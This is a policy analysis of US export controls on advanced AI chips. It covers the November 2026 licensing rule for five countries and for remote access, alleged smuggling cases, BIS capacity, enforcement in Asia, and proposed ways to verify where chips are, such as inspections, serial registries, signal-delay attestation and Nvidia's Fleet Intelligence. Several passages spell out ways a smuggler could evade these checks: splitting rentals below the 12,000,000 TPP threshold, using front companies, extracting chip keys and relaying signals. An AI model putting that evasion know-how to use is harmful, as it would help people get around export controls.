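The end user named on an export licence is still initially identified by the buyer. Officials can check that name better than most sellers can, but they normally check it once, before the goods leave.

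### The rule of November 2026

An interim final rule took effect on 19 November 2026, with public comments open until 19 January 2027. It requires a licence from BIS to send advanced chips and servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The requirement also covers transfers within those countries, so a Malaysian company needs a licence to sell its servers to another company in Malaysia. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

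According to Morrison Foerster, no licence is needed under the five-country requirement if the ultimate consignee or end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as whoever makes the shipment or transfer reports it. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping a data centre in Johor without waiting for BIS to approve the sale. BIS still gets a record of the recipient from the report.

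This exception is sensible for large cloud companies, which have a lot to lose and are easy to find. It is riskier for a small, unknown company. BIS could limit that risk by requiring a licence from any American buyer that can't show it already has a data-centre business.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS gives no country-by-country evidence for its choice of countries. A good deal of that evidence is public for the four Asian countries. Janford's alleged route ran through Malaysia and Thailand, ALX Solutions allegedly used freight forwarders in Singapore, and Megaspeed has an Indonesian subsidiary that investigators have searched. None of these cases involves Brazil, so BIS should explain why Brazil is on the list.

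The same article discusses how much new licences can achieve compared with better enforcement of the old rules. If the allegations are true, the shipments to China were already illegal. The new requirement mainly gives officials a chance to ask questions before the hardware leaves, which helps only if they have time to ask them.

### Three known schemes under the new rule

| Scheme | Would it need a licence now? | How the buyer could still hide the end user |
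|---|---|---|
| Company-1, the Southeast Asian pass-through buyer in the Super Micro case | Yes, if it is in one of the four Asian countries | Give BIS the same false leases, then send the servers on after delivery |
| Janford Realtor, the Florida front company, with recipients in Malaysia and Thailand | Yes, for the exports to those recipients | Claim to be the end user itself, or conceal the export |
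| The Japanese company that was allegedly to order servers for Shuwei Shao | Not because of its location | Place the order as planned |

The rule would probably have helped most with Company-1. Its $2.5 billion of purchases would have appeared in a series of applications, and an official adding them up could have asked where it had the 60 megawatts of power needed to run the hardware. Yih-Shyan Liaw allegedly got Super Micro's compliance holds lifted, but he could not have lifted a hold at BIS. BIS might still have approved the applications, since the defendants allegedly went on to deceive a Commerce inspector with replicas. The rule also might not have covered Company-1, because prosecutors have said only that it is in "Southeast Asia", and some countries there, such as the Philippines, are not among the five.

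Janford is a harder case. It would not qualify for the exception just by being an American purchaser, because the exception depends on who the ultimate consignee or end user is. If the delivery address named a Thai firm, the exporter would need a licence. But Janford could rent a warehouse in Bangkok and declare that it would run the chips there itself. The exporter would then file a report instead of a licence application, and the chips could reach China before anyone at BIS read the report.

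A smuggler can also avoid creating any record of the user. The sale of baseboards to Hao Global looked domestic, so Lenovo would have had no reason to apply for a licence under the new rule either. The ring later allegedly declared its exports as adapters. Licensing officers never see goods that an exporter has misdeclared, so catching them remains a job for customs officers and investigators.

In the Japanese case, the seller would need a licence only if it knew, in the legal sense, about a prohibited user or use. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Konstantin Pilz, founder of the research group Center for Technology and Statecraft, expects smuggling networks to move to Japan, Taiwan and Europe. Moving takes effort, because a smuggler needs new freight companies, a new warehouse and a local buyer that could plausibly use the hardware. But the Secretary's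 power to add countries helps only after somebody notices the new route.

### Computing power rented from abroad

A Chinese developer can rent a server instead of smuggling one. Every shipping document can then be correct without naming the user of the computing power. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and confirmed this in 2014.

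Under the November rule, a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they are for a data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The same applies if the customers' ultimate parent is headquartered there. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

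"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the conversion is:

TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip many of the zeros in a calculation. BIS does not count this speedup, so using the higher figure would wrongly put the threshold at 379 chips.

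A cluster of 758 H100s would fill about 95 eight-chip servers, cost about $38 million at $400,000 per server, and draw just under a megawatt. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. That would take about five months on 758 chips. A customer just below the threshold could therefore train a respectable model, though not quickly, and would be far behind the largest developers.

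The threshold applies to one data centre or to a group of linked ones. Morrison Foerster explain that sites count as linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators and get 3,500 without any site exceeding the threshold. This would be awkward for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would work well for running finished models, because each site can answer its own users' requests.

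BIS describes the restricted customer as "an entity" in one passage and as "companies" in another, so it is unclear whether operators should count each customer's chips separately or together. An operator with two unrelated Chinese customers, each renting 400 H100s, would be wise to add the two rentals together until BIS says otherwise.

### Who is behind the account

Suppose a data centre operator in Johor obtains a licence in its own name. It leases half of its servers to a cloud company, which rents 1,000 chips to a start-up in Singapore that works for a developer in Hangzhou. The rule covers indirect access, so the arrangement needs a licence. But the operator knows only about the cloud company, which knows only about the start-up.

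A front company is better suited to renting chips than to buying them, because a renter needs no warehouse, freight company or electricity supply, and an inspector will find every server installed and running. Checking whether the customer could power the chips, which was the best test of Janford, is therefore useless for rentals. The source of the customer's money is a better clue. At a rough guess of $2 an hour per chip, renting 758 H100s for a year costs about $13 million, and a start-up with three employees should be able to explain where that money comes from.

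The rule also applies if a data centre begins to serve Chinese customers above the threshold after its chips arrive. Its owner or operator then has to get a licence, even if it took no part in the original export. Data centres that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, ninety days from the effective date, to get a licence. BIS says those that don't may "face future export restrictions".

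BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks videos or products for users of social media and online shops. The chips that run these systems can also train a language model, so the exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips. An operator that rents out whole servers may be unable to see what software runs on them. It would then have to rely on the customer's description or monitor the work more closely than many honest customers would accept.

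Lawyers disagree with BIS about what the law was before November. Wiley Rein says American export controls did not previously bar data centres from giving Chinese customers remote access. Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier arrangements of this kind. An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions has a strong argument that it did nothing wrong, at least if it had not promised BIS or its supplier to keep such customers out.

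### Data centres in the United States

The control leaves out computing power rented inside the United States, probably because the rule regulates exports, re-exports and transfers of chips, and chips in an American data centre have not left the country. Rogelberg cites an estimate from the Center for Technology and Statecraft that about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips comes from American data centres. ByteDance accounts for most of that. The center expects it to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips there by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. At two and a half H100s per Blackwell, the central estimate is about 200 times the threshold for a foreign data centre.

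Not all of this is a loss for the United States. Rogelberg notes that ByteDance owns 19.9% of TikTok's American business, so some of the chips may serve TikTok instead of a Chinese AI laboratory. American agencies can also collect intelligence more easily at home, which may be why Chinese companies mostly rent elsewhere.

Closing this gap would probably require a new law. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, reports that the House has passed a revised Remote Access Security Act, after an earlier version stalled in the Senate. Industry groups and foreign governments are wary of giving BIS such broad power over a service that crosses borders. Their concern is reasonable, because a law that treats logging in as an export needs to define which logins it covers.

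Remote access to chips is easier to cut off than physical possession, because a cloud operator can close an account in minutes, while US officials can't switch off a smuggled server in Shenzhen. Jensen Huang told senators in December that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and having them, which is about right for training a model but not for enforcement. If Chinese demand can't be eliminated, US officials are better off with rental to a known customer than with an unrecorded shipment.

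### Licences for H200s in China

Since January 2026, exporters have also been able to apply for licences to send H200s to China itself, which BIS decides case by case. These sales should produce the best records, since a named Chinese company receives the chips openly. BIS caps the volume of a chip that can go to China at 50% of what American customers get. It also expects the consignee to carry out KYC checks that prevent unauthorised remote access. In addition, the recipient must have shown sufficient security procedures, the exports must not divert foundry capacity from American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product's performance (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

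BIS can check some of this without leaving the country. It can compare sales records to check the volume limit, and the laboratory can confirm that the product is an H200 and not a faster chip, but neither check shows who uses it.

Only the KYC condition concerns the user, and it is the hardest to verify. The Chinese consignee keeps the records and decides who gets an account. American officers can visit a company in China only if the Chinese government cooperates. China's Data Security Law of 2021 also requires a company to get official approval before giving data stored in China to a foreign law-enforcement agency, so a consignee that wanted to prove its compliance might not be allowed to share its records.

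An export licence may name the end user accurately but omit its links to the defence industry. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) notes that Shanghai Maritime University, which sought restricted chips to control a container terminal, has supplied a ship-design institute that belongs to a state-owned defence manufacturer. If the university received H200s under a licence, the form could truthfully list a civilian end user and purpose. An official would have to know about the university's link to the institute, and then decide whether a promise to keep civilian and defence work separate was credible.

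BIS can refuse such applications or ask the exporter for regular lists of a consignee's largest customers. If a Chinese cloud company refused to provide a list, the refusal would at least be useful information. But it would be unwise to treat these licences as proof of who is using the chips. A strong case for approving them has to rest on other grounds, such as the value of keeping Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia.

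### The officials who review the applications

BIS had a budget of about $191 million a year before its recent $44 million increase, and that covered all its work, from machine tools to night-vision equipment. It probably has a little over 500 export-control staff, a number the administration wants to double, and in recent years it has received close to 40,000 licence applications annually. It has had about a dozen export control officers abroad, and as recently as early 2025 a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia.

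If BIS got 1,000 more applications a year for the five countries, and a proper review of the buyer's site, owners and customers took forty hours, it would need about twenty extra people, which is affordable. Site visits are a bigger problem, because one officer making two a week would need ten years to see 1,000 sites. BIS would have to choose which sites to visit, presumably starting with the largest orders.

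It is unclear how firmly the Bureau of Industry and Security will apply a rule that others wrote for it. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the Commerce Department as rushing to show that it was cracking down, after reports that it had knowingly ignored smuggling. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December.

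The administration issued the rule just as President Trump was leaving for a trip that included a meeting with Xi Jinping. It had already suspended the 50 percent rule on ownership as part of a trade deal. Companies may reasonably wonder whether it would trade away the licence requirement too. A data-centre operator that expects the requirement to be dropped has less reason to invest in checking its customers.

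### Permits and enforcement in Asia

A US export licence is easier to enforce if the country that receives the goods has its own controls. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit and thirty days' notice to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips from Malaysia, and whether they had done so lawfully. A permit office could also compare its records with China's import figures, since Malaysia's and China's figures for their server trade have differed by billions of dollars.

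Singapore has relied on its ordinary criminal law, charging three men with fraud in 2025 for allegedly lying to server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. End-user statements are therefore useful even when the buyer's country does not enforce American export rules, because a false statement can still be a crime there. This approach depends on the supplier having asked who the end user was and kept the answer.

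Taiwan added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of restricted buyers in June 2025, so Taiwanese companies need a government permit to supply them with controlled technology. Like the Entity List, Taiwan's list does little against a new front company. Taiwan's customs records are more useful because factories there build many AI servers, and Super Micro sent Company-1's machines through its facilities on the island.

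Governments in the region have been more cautious about the November rule than openly opposed to it. Ang reports that Singapore defended its reputation as a business hub and said it was reviewing the details with American authorities. Indonesia asked its industry about the effect on investment, particularly in data centres. Kirida Bhaopichitr, Thailand's vice minister for commerce, said the country did not want to be a transshipment hub and would scrutinise data centres more closely. Serene Nah, Asia-Pacific head of the American data-centre company Digital Realty, stressed that the rule was still interim.

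BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status under American export rules. These threats give governments a reason to cooperate, but they could also discourage a government from looking for smugglers if it concludes that finding them would only provide evidence against it. A country that reports diversion and prosecutes those responsible should get easier licensing.

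Local governments can help trace chips. In 2026, Indonesian officials raided the office of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary at the FBI's request, as part of an effort to trace the company's Nvidia chips. According to a Straits Times report that Ang cites, they found unused server racks with the GPUs missing, which suggests that nobody had installed the chips there.

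## Checking where the hardware is after delivery

Investigators could tell from the empty racks at Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary that the chips were somewhere else, but not where. Researchers have proposed several ways to check where hardware is after delivery without relying on the buyer's word. BIS already uses the oldest one, site visits.

| Method | Who would carry it out | Main cost | Main weakness |
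|---|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | BIS officers or outside auditors | Travel and trained staff | The owner can prepare for a visit it expects |
| Live video | The same people, from a distance | Secure cameras and video links | The owner controls what is in front of the camera |
| Registry of serial numbers | BIS | Keeping the entries current | Nobody registers an illegal sale |
| Return requests | BIS or auditors, with help from embassies | Secure storage, shipping and downtime | A smuggler may get the chip back in time |
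| Signal delay | Chip makers or an independent operator | New firmware and a network of servers | It can't locate a chip that is switched off |

### Site inspections

Avellar and Grunewald set out the steps of a thorough inspection. The company first sends the inspectors its export papers, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will meet them. At the site, the inspectors check the staff's credentials, compare a random sample of servers with the list and look for labels that someone has moved. They take photographs stamped with the time and place, then file a report that explains any gaps.

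The replica servers in the Super Micro case showed that reading stickers is not enough. Each modern AI chip has a unique built-in cryptographic key that can sign a random message. An inspector can send the message to a running server and check the signature to confirm that the server contains a genuine chip. A replica can't pass this check, which is called attestation. Attestation takes longer than reading a label, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening with serial numbers and confirming with attestation.

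They rate site inspections as highly effective but expensive, and would reserve them for risky exports. The main constraint is staff. Sending two auditors abroad for a week might cost $15,000, at a rough guess, which is trivial next to an order worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But BIS has few officers abroad and does not yet have accredited auditors to send instead.

Inspectors can also search thoroughly in the wrong place. In its early years, the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspecting individual nuclear facilities, which Avellar and Grunewald count among the reasons it missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. The agency later began to use a much broader range of information about each country. An export officer who visits only the address on the end-user statement has a similar problem, because diverted servers will be at an undeclared address.

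### How many servers to check

Inspectors rarely need to look at every machine. If a company should have *N* servers, *M* of them are missing, and the inspector asks to see *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is:

P = 1 − [(N − M)/N × (N − M − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − M − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)]

Each fraction is the chance that the next server is present, given that all the earlier ones were. When *n* is small compared with *N*, the result is close to 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ, where *m* is the share of servers that are missing.

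Suppose an inspector has to check a stock of 2,107 servers, worth about $840 million at $400,000 each. If 10% are missing, checking 29 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing server. If only 1% are missing, the same chance requires about 280 checks. At fifteen minutes per server, 29 checks take one person a day and 280 take almost two working weeks.

The size of the stock makes little difference to the number of checks needed. With 10% missing, 29 checks would also be enough for 20,000 servers. Small losses take many more checks to detect. To have a 95% chance of finding a single missing server among the 2,107, an inspector would have to check 2,002 of them.

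Sampling can therefore detect diversion on the scale of the largest alleged cases. Nvidia's first audit did not find 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips. If those chips had really been missing, seven random checks would have had about a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. Diversion of a few hundred chips to a weapons laboratory is much harder to detect. If 21 of the 2,107 servers, holding 168 chips, were gone, 29 random checks would have about a 75% chance of missing all of them.

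These figures depend on three assumptions:

- **The list is true.** If the company has left the diverted servers off it, every server the inspector asks for will be there. The list has to come from sales and shipping records instead.
- **The choice is random.** The inspector should draw the serial numbers on arrival. If the company knows them a week earlier, it can borrow back those machines, and if its staff choose the rack, the sample means very little.
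- **Nobody can fake a server.** A replica that passes the check counts as a server that is present.

A server missing from its logged location does not prove diversion. If staff have moved 1% of the servers without updating the log, an inspector who checks 29 at random has about a 25% chance of finding at least one missing, even though nothing has left the company. The inspector should give the owner a short time to produce the missing machine, and draw a larger sample if the owner can't.

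### Live video

Video inspection lets an auditor check the hardware without travelling to the site. Avellar and Grunewald describe two kinds. In the first, fixed cameras watch the servers, and each camera is within view of another that would record anyone tampering with it. Each camera has its own cryptographic certificate, which lets the auditor confirm that the footage comes from that device. In the second, an employee carries a camera through the building and follows the auditor's instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code that the auditor has just made up.

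The unpredictable instructions are meant to defeat recordings and deepfakes. Software that generates video in real time could still make an empty server hall look full, so Avellar and Grunewald also suggest surrounding the equipment with laser scanners, as nuclear inspectors do. A forger would then have to fool two kinds of sensor at once. Avellar and Grunewald rate both kinds of video inspection as moderately effective.

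CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, from a research group at Georgetown University, is more sceptical and prefers physical inspections. This seems justified when the auditor already distrusts the customer. Attestation would help less over video than in person, because a signed message shows that a genuine chip is running somewhere, but not that it is the one on camera. But a video call is a cheap way to follow up with an honest company that has already had one physical inspection.

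### A registry of serial numbers

All of these checks require a list of where each chip should be. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS keep a central registry of serial numbers and owners. Each exporter would enter the chips it sells, and each later seller would record the new owner. If the same serial number turned up in Johor and Bangkok, at least one of the chips would be fake or mislabeled.

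The entries would be reliable for the first sale and less reliable for each later one. A company that secretly sends servers to China will not register the buyer, so the registry would still list the company as the owner. That entry would still be useful, because an inspector would know whom to ask for the servers. In the earlier Frankfurt example, the California builder would register the Dutch reseller as the buyer, and BIS would keep asking the reseller about the chips until the reseller registered its German customer.

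A registry of American exports would be fairly easy to build, because manufacturers already record serial numbers. Extending it to resales abroad would require cooperation from foreign sellers and governments, which Avellar and Grunewald think may not be possible everywhere. CSET recommends giving one organisation the job of knowing where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner. That organisation could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

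### Asking for a chip back

With a registry, BIS could check chips without visiting. It could pick serial numbers at random and tell the owners to send in those chips, an idea that Avellar and Grunewald take from CNAS (2023). The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship each chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office, where staff would check that it was genuine and return it. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation.

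Avellar and Grunewald argue that return requests would add only slightly to the work data centres already do. They cite a study at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, which replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 GPUs a year because of faults. At that rate, the owner of 2,107 eight-chip servers would replace about 76 chips a year, and 29 return requests would increase that number by more than a third. The owner of only 2,000 chips would normally replace nine a year, and would have to remove more than three times as many for BIS. Small companies would bear a heavier burden because BIS would need to make almost as many requests for a small fleet as for a large one. BIS could lend out replacement chips, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest, or test small companies less strictly.

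They rate the method as highly effective, while CSET considers mail-in inspections insufficiently secure. One possible weakness is the 48-hour deadline. A flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours, so a smuggler who still had access to the chip could probably get it back in time. Retrieving 29 chips at once would be much harder, especially if they had gone to several customers, who would have to take them out of working servers. A large batch of requests with a 24-hour deadline would therefore be more convincing than an occasional request for one chip.

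Embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a swapped label or a replica. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

### What a fast reply proves

The remaining method uses the chip itself. GPS is a poor fit, because satellite signals don't reach the inside of a data centre, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from 2024, instead recommended measuring signal delay, which is less precise than GPS but harder to fake. It works like this:

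1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random message.
2. The chip signs the message with its built-in key and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the round trip took.

Nobody can prepare the reply in advance, because the message is random. And since no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

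greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a landmark in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300,000 km/s × 0.004 s ÷ 2 = 600 km away. Over optical fibre the limit is about 400 km, because each kilometre adds about 10 microseconds to the round trip, according to Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues' *5G CATS* (2026). The chip could be in Johor or Kuala Lumpur, but not in China. Even Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds at the speed of light.

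A reply after 30 milliseconds reveals very little about where a chip is. The chip could be up to 4,500 km away, which includes Shanghai, but it could also be in Johor behind a busy network, a slow computer or an indirect cable route. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be, but it can rarely show that the chip is somewhere else. An honest owner has to make sure that replies arrive quickly enough, and can repeat the test when the network is less busy.

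### Cost and ways to cheat

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million chips, the landmark cost is at most $12.50 per chip per year. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* estimates that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide.

Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* reports that CSET researchers simulated more than ten million scenarios to compare signal delay with physical inspections. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay did. This strongly supports using signal delay first, although the result depends on assumptions about how well smugglers can cheat, and there is little real data on that. CSET still wants inspections to follow up leads, since a late reply from a chip gives investigators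 nothing to seize.

The obvious way to cheat is to shorten the route. Legitimate traffic often takes slow paths through the internet, so the landmark's operator has to allow extra time. A smuggler with a fast private line can use that allowance to hide about 100 km of extra distance for each spare millisecond. Placing landmarks close to the approved data centres reduces the allowance.

A smuggler with physical access to a chip might also be able to extract its key, as Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. A cheap computer in Johor could then answer quickly on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. They propose recognising each GPU by small differences in its hardware instead. They re-identified up to 100% of GPUs in small tests, but telling apart a few million chips would be much harder.

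Signal delay also can't locate hardware in a crate, because a chip can reply only when it is running and connected, and servers often disappear while they are still crated. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) relays a Reuters report that US authorities used a cruder method, hiding tracking devices in the packaging of selected shipments and sometimes inside the servers. This can show where a diverted crate went, but only if officials suspected the shipment beforehand and the smugglers don't find the tracker.

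### Nvidia's software

Nvidia already has software that can estimate a chip's location. It began as an optional service for monitoring things like power use and temperature, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the software, now called Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

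Nvidia describes a small program that runs on the customer's computers, sends measurements to Nvidia's cloud service and uses attestation to check the GPUs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service combines these measurements with signal delay and covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia has said that "millions" of controlled GPUs are in use. If that means at least two million, and the service still covers only slightly more than 100,000, it covers about 5% of them or less.

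Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date, and cites CSET's estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. A check that accurate can distinguish Malaysia from China, but not always Johor from Singapore. It would also miss a sale to the data centre next door, even though such a sale may need a licence under the November rule.

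Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the owner controls the computer that runs the program and can switch the program off. Nvidia's leverage is commercial. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud companies in the region must join the monitoring programme to become official partners. A company that wants to keep buying chips has good reason to stay connected, but one that planned a single large purchase has much less.

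### A radio inside the chip

Rajaraman and colleagues propose putting a 5G radio, the cryptographic key and a lock into the same package as the GPU, which would make the check harder to switch off. Each approved site would have its own 5G cell, run by a licensed phone company rather than the chip's owner. The chip would receive a message and reply over the radio, without going through the owner's computers. The phone company's records would confirm which cell the chip had used.

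After each successful check, the chip would get a short "lease" to keep computing. If a check failed, the chip would stop when its lease ran out and resume after the next success. The system would flag a chip that failed nine or more checks out of 1,000. If compliant chips fail one check in 1,000 at random, the chance of wrongly flagging one is about one in a million per 1,000 checks.

In simulations, a fast type of 5G connection reduced the spread of honest reply times to 2.6 milliseconds. At 100 km per millisecond, a chip could be about 260 km from its approved site without being detected. The system caught every attempt to relay signals from 300 km away, while with ordinary 5G the distance had to be 2,000 km. A margin of 260 km is precise enough for a site in Singapore, but Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a smuggler might use an approved site there to relay signals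 for chips inside China.

The results come from simulations of a single device on a cell with no other traffic, and Rajaraman and colleagues have not simulated the check against the phone company's records. The design also requires new chips, so it would not work on those already in use. Fleet Intelligence is a much weaker check but works on existing hardware.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of checking. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes his approval as the last needed to attach the act to the annual defence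 bill.

By 8 December the House's version of that bill included the act, and Bloomberg reported that Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). It is not yet law.

The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the March text, under which the mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as "periodic on-site audits". Commerce would decide what is feasible. Signal delay is one option, but the act does not prescribe it.

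Rehman objects that a "periodic" audit need not be a surprise, so a company could move hardware before the auditors arrived. But periodic audits can be unannounced, and Commerce could require this in its regulations. Rehman also considers a year too long to wait. CSET would rather let companies try different methods first and have BIS choose among them after a test period. Commerce can address both concerns by starting early with methods that already work, such as surprise inspections of large customers.

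### Privacy, security and cost

Chip makers have opposed the act on practical grounds. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, recalled Nvidia's staff privately telling him "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not confirm this or put it in writing. Nvidia's own software is better evidence that tracking is feasible, and it weakens the claim in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) that tracking is not viable.

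In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, an engineer at the chip maker Infineon says that location tracking would have turned a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one. An extra $3 would ruin the market for such a cheap part, but it hardly matters on an H100 that costs over $20,000. Measuring location by signal delay also needs no new hardware on Nvidia's current chips.

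Operators may object on privacy grounds to anyone knowing where their machines are. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the act, replies that a location check confirms only a chip's approximate region and doesn't reveal the models or data on it. It adds that chip companies already collect much more than this. This reply is convincing for a check that only measures signal delay, but weaker for Fleet Intelligence, which sends Nvidia a stream of other measurements along with the location.

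Foreign customers may fear that a tracking feature could also let Washington shut down their chips. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible back doors. According to TechRound, Nvidia says it cannot control machines through its software. Signing a message does not require an off switch. But the fear has some basis, because IAPS mentions remotely locking misplaced chips as a future possibility, and the 5G design has a built-in lock. Foreign customers would more readily accept a law that required location checks and explicitly forbade remote shutdown.

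CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises the related worry that tracking could push buyers towards chip makers outside the United States. Few customers could switch soon, since Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Some data centres keep their machines off the internet for security, so signal delay can't show where those machines are. The Center for AI Safety suggests auditing these data centres on site, which the March text would allow.

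### Silent chips and unknown users

A chip that stops replying may be in Shenzhen, but it may also be broken, in storage or behind a new firewall. At an annual failure rate of 0.45%, a company with 16,856 chips would expect one or two to break in an average week. If 2,000 stopped replying in the same week, hardware faults would be very unlikely to explain it, though a network failure could well do so. BIS could ask the owner to reconnect the chips, then request the return of some or send an inspector. Stored chips are the easiest case to settle because the owner can open the boxes.

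Chips that never reply need the most attention. Diverted servers may go straight from an airport to China without ever connecting to a landmark. Detecting this requires a registry that lists chips from the day of export and a deadline for their first reply. The deadline has to allow for delays in building data centers and connecting them to the grid, which also gives smugglers some time.

Senator Elizabeth Warren said chips should carry tags "so we can tell what country it goes to". The methods here could largely achieve that for chips that stay connected. But an inspector can't use them to identify who is using a chip, because a rented server will pass every location check whoever the customer is. For cloud companies, Avellar and Grunewald propose a separate audit of how much computing capacity each customer receives, which they rate as moderately effective.
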